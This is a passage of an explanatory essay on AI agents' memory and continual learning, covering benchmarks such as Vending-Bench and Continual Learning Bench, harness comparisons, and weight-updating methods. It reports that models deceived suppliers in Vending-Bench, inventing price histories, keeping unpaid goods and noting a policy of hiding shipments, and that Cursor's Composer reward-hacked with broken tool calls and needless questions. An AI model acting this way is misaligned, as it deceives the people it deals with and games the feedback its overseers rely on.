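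In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The maintenance assistant could probably convert a well-tested part of the codebase by itself, but the team would still have to judge whether the new design was good.

### Keeping information through a simulated year

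Long simulations are closer to a month of maintenance because an agent must remember old agreements while new problems arrive. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, models run a vending machine business in San Francisco for a simulated year. An agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee for the machine's location. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries can arrive late, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

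A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and an average of 60 to 100 million output tokens, which is 60 to 100 times the capacity of a million-token window. The agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. If it agrees on a price with a supplier in March, it will probably need a note to hold the supplier to that price in September.

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
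| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,500 |

Each average comes from five or six runs, and the margins of error are often above $1,000, so the order of neighbouring entries in the table means little. The samples are small because runs are expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 60 million tokens would cost $3,000.

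According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of declining performance. They are also good at finding low prices, so the balance measures business skill as well as memory. A model could forget half of what its suppliers promised and still make money by negotiating hard. The benchmark can't separate skill from memory without a comparison run in which the agent has no notes.

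Andon Labs has also started a test with real businesses, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. By early December 2026, eight of these businesses, including one that offered same-day funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures are a poor guide to how the agents will do over a year. But good results in the simulation had not quickly led to profits outside it.

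### Goal drift

*Goal drift* is a gradual departure from an assigned goal during a project. Vending-Bench makes this less likely because the instruction to maximise the agent's balance is in the system prompt, which a harness normally includes in every call. The agent needs its notes only for details such as who a supplier is. The maintenance assistant's database migration lacks the protection of a repeated instruction if the plan appeared only in an early conversation.

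The agents in the simulation pursued their goal single-mindedly. Their prompt made the final balance the only thing that counted, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, which preserved the dishonest practice as they would a useful fact.

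This behaviour served the stated goal, so it isn't drift in the usual sense. But a user would expect an agent to pursue the goal within ordinary limits such as honesty, and the final balance doesn't show whether it did.

A controlled test of drift would need two groups of runs with the same model, goal and length. One group would run without interruption, and the other would include side tasks or pressures that pull against the goal. Researchers could compare the share of actions that serve the goal at several points in each run. For the maintenance assistant, they could use the same migration in both groups but add 200 unrelated bug reports between the migration's stages for only one group. A steady bank balance in Vending-Bench shows that an agent can stay productive, but it doesn't measure how well the agent resists such pressures.

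### Measuring improvement from feedback

An agent that does well on its fortieth task may have learned from the first 39 or may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running every system twice on the same sequence of problems. In one run it keeps its accumulated experience, and in the other it starts afresh on every problem. For problem t, the gain is:

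gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(fresh start)

A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare different tasks, the benchmark divides the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average fresh) / (maximum − average fresh)

One task consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, and a system needs 12 queries from a fresh start and 6 with experience. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is half of the possible increase of 0.8, so its normalised gain is 50%. A stronger system that needs 6 queries either way has the same final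 reward but a normalised gain of zero.

The other tasks involve adapting to a codebase, mapping radio transmitters, comparing studies of disease outbreaks, predicting sales and playing poker. Two or three experts in each field reviewed the tasks. Each task contains patterns that a model could not have learned in training, such as the layout of a particular codebase, so a system has to discover them during the sequence.

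### Which memory designs helped

Asawa and colleagues tested several memory designs with the same models. *Full history* keeps every earlier problem and result in the context until the window is full. In the *notepad* design, the model updates a set of notes that the harness puts into the next prompt. Mem0 extracts short memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each problem. Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compact it.

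| Model | Memory design | Normalised gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

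All of these systems did better on average with experience than without it, so the workarounds produce some learning across problems. But even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available to it.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than systems built to manage memory. The results for ACE fit this conclusion, as it cost over three times as much as full history and gained less than half as much, but Mem0's gain and cost were almost identical to those of full history. The confidence intervals for these two GPT-5.4 systems are also wide, at about ±6 and ±9 percentage points.

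A high gain can also come from a poor start. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad version gained 18.2%, but its reward after experience was only 3.5% on a scale where zero is GPT-5.4's performance from a fresh start. Full history with the same model scored 22.3% on that scale, so a user who wants good work would prefer it.

The kind of task mattered as much as the design. Sonnet 4.6 with full history learned sales prediction quickly, and its rewards rose by the third problem and stayed high. It also built an accurate map of radio transmitters over 90 scans. The transmitter task resembles the account-number problem the maintainer warned about, because the agent has to remember transmitters that can go silent for a long time.

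The same system gained almost nothing on the codebase, poker and disease studies. The codebase result is the most relevant to the maintenance assistant. The gain there may have been small because an agent with no memory can reread the files and recover much of what it knew. In the disease studies, superficial correlations seem to have misled every system.

### Holding on to old lessons

Some tasks change partway through. For instance, a migration renames tables and reformats columns in the product database, so some earlier knowledge becomes false. Asawa and colleagues use these changes to divide gain into two parts. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem after a change, before the system has had any feedback on the new version. *Plasticity* is the gain on the problems that follow.

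Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad learned most stably but adapted less well to new information. Full history with the same model and Claude Code adapted quickly. GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability with full history or ACE, so most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to one version and disappeared after a change. The maintenance assistant needs both stability and adaptability. After the switch to another database library, it should keep the rule that every fix comes with a test but drop its notes on how to use the first library.

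The models commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The sequences contain only tens of problems. The models date from spring 2026, so newer systems may do better. Asawa and colleagues also tested only designs that keep the model's weights fixed.

A sequence of unrelated tasks can fail to show whether memory works. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sequences in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. It compares these with ordinary sequences, where such opportunities aren't guaranteed, in coding, online research and language reasoning.

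Memory designs barely differed in performance on the ordinary sequences, while the controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs helped an agent pick up new knowledge. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back from the sequence, memory often improved performance only slightly and sometimes lowered it. Shu and colleagues built their own memory system, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills but filters out unreliable experiences.

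Two other benchmarks gave similar results. *ContinualSkillBench* has five sets of 100 connected tasks. Working through them in order generally improved results, but the size of the improvement varied widely across models and subjects. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) simulates office work, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. It also found that continual learning is a major difficulty for current harnesses.

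### Revising plans in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out what to do without instructions. The benchmark has 135 small turn-based games, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. An agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and change its plan when new information contradicts it. People can solve all of the games. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private set, which the organisers keep off the internet.

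GPT-6 Astra has since reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares its efficiency with that of about 500 members of the public. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Random trial and error would take far more actions than a person needs, so Astra must have worked out many of the rules early.

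In a separate test, Astra could write and run code while playing a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find a route through the maze. When it met guards, it added a program with rules for combat, and later another to predict patrol movements. A further program compared its predictions with what happened. This comparison is important for revising plans because the agent can learn from a failed prediction that one of its rules is wrong before it builds more of the plan on that rule.

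Current systems therefore pass this test when the rules are fixed and every action gives clear feedback. The games are deterministic, and ARC Prize points out that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Nobody changes the goal partway through a game, whereas the maintenance team does so when it chooses a different database library.

The database task in Continual Learning Bench is closer to that situation, and the agents there were slow to give up outdated beliefs. The two results are not directly comparable, because its agents used older models than GPT-6 Astra and the tasks involve different skills. Forming a first theory of an unfamiliar game is easier than noticing that a theory that worked for weeks is no longer true.

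### How much comes from the harness

To find out what a harness contributes, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the software around it, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between calls, and it compacts long conversations.

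| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the same weights, switching from the Standard harness to the second one raised the score at low effort from 17.5% to 98.0%. The second harness also cost less at every setting. On games that both versions solved, it was about 3.7 times as fast and used about half as many tokens. With the Standard harness, the model probably had to work out again what it had left out of its notes. The second harness added both preserved reasoning and compaction, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

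Vending-Bench instead compares different models running the same simulated business with the same kinds of tools. GPT-6 Astra finished with about twice as much money as GPT-5.5. Across the leading models, the final balance has risen by about $822 for each month later that a model was released. Since the tools stayed the same, most of that improvement must come from the models, including any training that made them better at taking notes and setting reminders.

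Continual Learning Bench varied both parts for three models. The numbers are normalised gains:

| Model | Full history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

With full history, the choice of model made a difference of up to 19 percentage points, while changing the memory design made a difference of 3 to 12 points. The notepad lowered the gains of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with it, but by less than the margin of error. A memory design that works for one model may therefore be a bad choice for another.

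More capable models did not always learn more. With full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash, also with full history, gained 16.4%, much more than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. General ability and the ability to use recent experience seem to be partly separate.

Many public rankings change the model and the harness together, so they can't show how much each contributes. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, Astra scores 67 for coding in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 70 in Claude Code. The three-point difference could come from the model or the harness. METR's horizons have a similar limitation because its staff choose a suitable harness for each model. That is reasonable for measuring the best a model can do, but part of the growth in horizons may come from better harnesses.

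Harness design alone may explain some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system with a reported score of 100% on the public games in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho keeps one growing conversation per game. It can also have another agent build a working simulation of the rules, which it tests against the game so far before using it to plan. Its developers could study the public games in advance, so the score is weaker evidence than a result on the semi-private set.

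The best experiment would run an old model and a new one through both of ARC Prize's harnesses. If GPT-5.5 also scored close to 100% with preserved reasoning, most of the apparent jump between spring and September would come from the harness. If it stayed near zero, the newer model would have gained the ability in training, and the harness would only reveal it. ARC Prize now plans to publish results for both harnesses, which will make this comparison possible for future models.

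## Whether a frozen model can learn, and the alternative of updating its weights

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but its weights are the same afterwards as before. Some researchers conclude that such a model has not learned anything, and that no harness or memory system can make it a full agent. The best known is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, sums up Sutton's position as a claim that language models can't learn on the job, however large they get. The argument has three premises:

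1. A full agent must keep learning from its own experience.
2. Learning that lasts and carries over to new situations requires changes to the weights.
3. The workarounds developers use after release leave the weights fixed.

These premises imply that a frozen model with workarounds cannot be a full agent. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of them or dispute the meaning of "full agent".

Sutton bases the need for continual learning on the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent. Training therefore cannot cover the particular clients, colleagues and habits that an agent will encounter in one workplace. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. A model trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen could fit that prediction, but it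 would not fit their idea of *streams*, in which an agent learns from one long experience instead of separate sessions. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) explains that separate sessions make it hard for a model to adapt as its environment changes.

Sutton told Patel that what a continual learner learns "just goes into the weights". Patel argues for the same conclusion in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, using the example of a long line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each student tries it once and writes notes for the next. Patel argues that no sequence of notes would let the last student play well on the first try.

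The remaining premise describes current products. Asked about chatbots' memory features in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and the co-founder of his company Oak Lab, Sutton points out that "their weights never change".

### How much work fits in one context

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that a very capable system needs to keep learning on the job. In February 2026 he told Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning may together provide all or most of what is needed. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". A person would need days or weeks to read a million words. A new engineer may take six months to learn a codebase that a model can read into its context. Amodei also said that unfamiliarity with the codebase ranks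 low among complaints about Claude Code.

Patel replied that software is a special case, because the codebase already records much of what a worker needs to know. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's preferences, which are not written down in one place. Amodei expects a future system to work these out from past edits, old interviews and conversations with staff. Codebases also leave some knowledge out. The maintenance assistant learned about the customer's nine-digit account numbers only because a maintainer mentioned them.

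Amodei also expects contexts to get longer, which he calls an engineering problem. At 400,000 tokens a day, the assistant would produce about 52 million tokens in 130 working days. The KV cache would take nearly 13 TB with the ordinary grouped-query attention in the earlier example, but about 140 GB with the compact design by Wei and colleagues. Memory may therefore be manageable, but it is less certain that a model could use so much text reliably, since leading models still lose accuracy on multi-step questions at one million tokens.

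Frozen models already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so a lot of valuable work evidently doesn't require lasting learning. But Seth Herd points out in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that METR's tasks may in effect be selected for needing little memory. Amodei's case is strongest for self-contained projects and weakest for jobs that depend on months of unwritten experience. He and Sutton also use different standards. Amodei expects trillions of dollars in revenue without continual learning, but that revenue would not make a frozen model a full agent in Sutton's sense.

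### Whether context and notes count as learning

Sutton told Patel that language models do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its approach is failing and try another. A harness can also save the text for later calls.

Javed replies that this results from earlier learning. In training, the model learned how to respond to different contexts, and new text only determines which response it gives.

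However, fixed machinery does not rule out learning. A computer's processor can train a neural network without changing its own circuits, because it stores the results in memory. In principle, a frozen model could likewise store what it learns in files, including programs it has written and tested. It is harder to say how much a model can gain from these files in practice.

The saxophone example makes notes look weaker than they are, because it involves fine muscle control, which is very hard to put into words, and students who start with no skill. A language model starts with broad skills and often lacks only a fact or a rule. "Every fix needs a test" is a complete lesson for a model that can already write tests, but notes are less likely to convey an experienced maintainer's sense of which designs will cause trouble in a year.

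In tests so far, frozen systems have learned only a little from experience. The best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. In other tests, including true scores in the context helped little more than including false ones.

Sutton also wants a system to keep forming new concepts, as a network does during training. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their body is. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet, a skill so basic that a written note could hardly replace it.

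Others see no need to choose between context and weights. Interconnects calls continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and says better management of a user's information could solve it. Herd expects developers to add memory gradually through context management, retrieval and fine-tuning, all of which already exist in limited forms. In his view, the main obstacle in 2025 was that agents were not yet competent enough to direct their own memory.

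### Training the next version on records of use

A product can still learn from use if its developer keeps retraining the model, as Cursor does with Composer. In March 2026, Cursor said it released a retrained version as often as every five hours. Its software turns users' reactions into training rewards.

According to a daily.dev summary, Cursor collects billions of tokens for this process. With Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest but come from real work rather than a benchmark.

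Javed accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because the update combines feedback from thousands or millions of people. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 others. For example, shared training might teach Composer to include tests more often, but it could not sensibly teach every user's copy that account numbers have nine digits, because that rule would be wrong for other codebases.

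### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious alternative is to update a separate copy of the model after each new experience. The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning new tasks "sacrifices proficiency on old tasks" (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*).

A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose earlier training set both weights to 0.5, so inputs of (1, 1) give the correct output, 1. A new example has inputs of (1, 0) and a correct output of 0, but the network gives 0.5. Training on this example lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0. The network now gets the new example right, but it gives 0.5 instead of 1 for (1, 1). Alternating between the two examples would move the weights toward 0 and 1, which fit both, but training only on the new example stops once its output is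 correct.

Mixing old examples into new training is called *replay*. Baylor College of Medicine's *How we remember could help AI be less forgetful* describes a version inspired by a similar process in the brain. Replay is harder for a large language model, because it was trained on trillions of tokens and has too many skills to cover in a short list.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, learned during training, so a new example barely moves most weights. He would also use *continual backprop*, which keeps adding new units with random weights so the network doesn't lose its capacity to learn. This is still a plan for models of this size. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods, and Oak Lab hopes to combine them over the next couple of years.

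### Updating a few weights during use

*Test-time training* changes some of a model's weights while it is in use, for instance by training it briefly on the worked examples that come with a problem. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a design that updates its core memory as it reads. Some methods discard the weight changes after each problem, but continual learning requires keeping them.

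Developers can limit the risk to old skills by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and freezing the rest. The usual type is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

W′ = W + AB

Here W is a frozen table of d × d weights, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. Training changes only A and B. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, W has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Because W is frozen, the change is easy to remove, but while the adapter (A and B) is active, it can still alter the model's answers on old tasks.

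SEAL, a 2025 method by Zweiger and colleagues, uses adapters to train a model on text that it writes itself:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several training texts based on it.
2. Software trains a separate copy of the model on each text, using LoRA.
3. It tests each copy and gives the text a reward of 1 if the copy has improved and 0 if not.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that earned rewards.

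So the model learns to prepare new material for its own training. But repeated updates can cause forgetting, and training a copy for every text takes a lot of compute.

### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, build on SEAL and try to reduce forgetting. Their model alternates between a wake phase, in which it processes new input, and a sleep phase, in which it takes in little or nothing new. Its memory is a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks pick up recent information but soon overwrite it, while slow blocks keep information for longer. Sleep starts just before a fast block is due to change:

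1. Software calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of low-rank weights, called an *expert*, to the next slower block.
3. It trains only this expert, so that the model with the new weights behaves like the model before the change. The training combines on-policy distillation with rewards for continuing the earlier model's texts as that model did.
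4. It applies the new weights and clears any experts that previous sleep phases added to the fast block.
5. In the *dreaming* stage, the model writes its own training texts, as in SEAL. Software adds a randomly chosen expert to the calculation, to combine knowledge that the model would not normally use together. It then trains copies on the most promising texts and rewards the texts that lead to improvement.

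The slow block's older weights stay frozen in step 3, so the new information doesn't overwrite them. To make this practical, developers can build the spare experts into the model and leave them switched off until needed. The space for new memories is then large but finite.

One experiment tested whether a model had stored facts from a passage in its weights. The model answered questions about the passage without having it in the context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage or on 200.

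| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on self-written text, which SEAL already did. The full sleep method adds 2 to 3 points to SEAL's scores. Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped, and even with the best method, the model got more than half the questions wrong. For isolated facts like these, a searchable file may well be more reliable.

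A translation test is more relevant to forgetting. Models learned from material on Manchu and Kalamang, first separately and then one after the other. In the sequential test, the ordinary in-context learner lost most of its gains, while the version with three consolidation stages translated nearly as well as when it had learned each language alone. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages, so updating the weights is not enough on its own.

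On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles with a few worked examples each, a model with 1 billion weights solved none through in-context learning, 10% with test-time training, 72.5% with SEAL and 80% with sleep. The researchers had left out tasks that were unsolvable under standard settings, and the test had only eight tasks, so the gap between SEAL and sleep amounts to less than one task. The large gap between in-context learning and SEAL is better evidence that changing weights can help, at least in a very small model.

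Google Research announced the framework more widely in October 2026, in *The sleep framework*. The experiments mostly used short tasks and models with 1 to 8 billion weights. A month-long agent project would involve many more updates and less clear feedback.

### The cost of separate weights

Even a reliable updating method would be expensive to offer to each user. The chip has to read the model's weights to write each token, but one reading can serve many conversations if they share the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 conversations in parallel. A user with a private set of weights might use over 100 times as much computing capacity per token. A large company with its own copy would lose much less efficiency, because it could generate enough traffic to run many conversations in parallel.

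Storage is a smaller problem if each user has only an adapter. A full copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB, or 140 petabytes for a million users. An adapter with 0.8% as many weights takes about 1.1 GB, or 1.1 petabytes for a million users. But the provider has to run each request on a machine that has the right adapter loaded. A commenter on Herd's essay argued that this would stop OpenAI from sending requests to whichever machine is free.

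Cursor's shared updates are the clearest case of a company already training a deployed model at scale on data from its use. No leading lab is known to update a general-purpose model separately for each user. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram describes its models as "always training", but this description alone does not show large-scale use. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within one or two years.

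### Testing a model that keeps changing

A developer can test a frozen model before release and know that customers will get the same weights. If the weights change every day, the test results soon go out of date. Patel notes that most alignment methods assume frozen weights. He knows of little research on keeping a constantly updated model from becoming deceptive, or on stopping users from planting harmful behaviour that spreads to others through shared updates. He suggests that any government inspections should be monthly or quarterly instead of once before release.

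Cursor tests each version before releasing it, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*. One version every five hours would mean about 144 in a 30-day month. If each had a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one in the month would be about 13%.

Learning from users has produced reward hacking. Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary questions instead of making edits that users might reject. Bad behavior stored in the weights is harder to find than a bad note, which a team can read and delete. Removing the behavior may also mean returning to an earlier version of the model and losing useful updates.

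### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most direct test would be to have two copies of the same model work on the same codebase for a month. One would stay frozen and keep the best notes it could, like the students in Patel's saxophone example. The other would keep notes and also update its weights. Both would have the same computing budget, and researchers would regularly test them on new tasks, on rules that had changed and on skills they had at the start.

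If the frozen copy levelled off while the other copy kept improving without losing old skills, Sutton and Patel would have strong evidence that lasting learning needs weight changes. If both improved equally, notes would be enough for that job. The test should include work that depends on taste or judgement as well as facts, since facts are the easiest to write down.

Developers' spending would also be evidence of whether models can learn in use. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, there is no point in training them beforehand on every program they might use. A lab whose model learns well in use should therefore spend less on such training.

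Amodei has also given a testable estimate. Patel asked him when Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI editor, after each had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, which would be between February 2027 and February 2029. If a frozen model with a long context meets that standard, Patel's best example of a job that requires continual learning will no longer hold.
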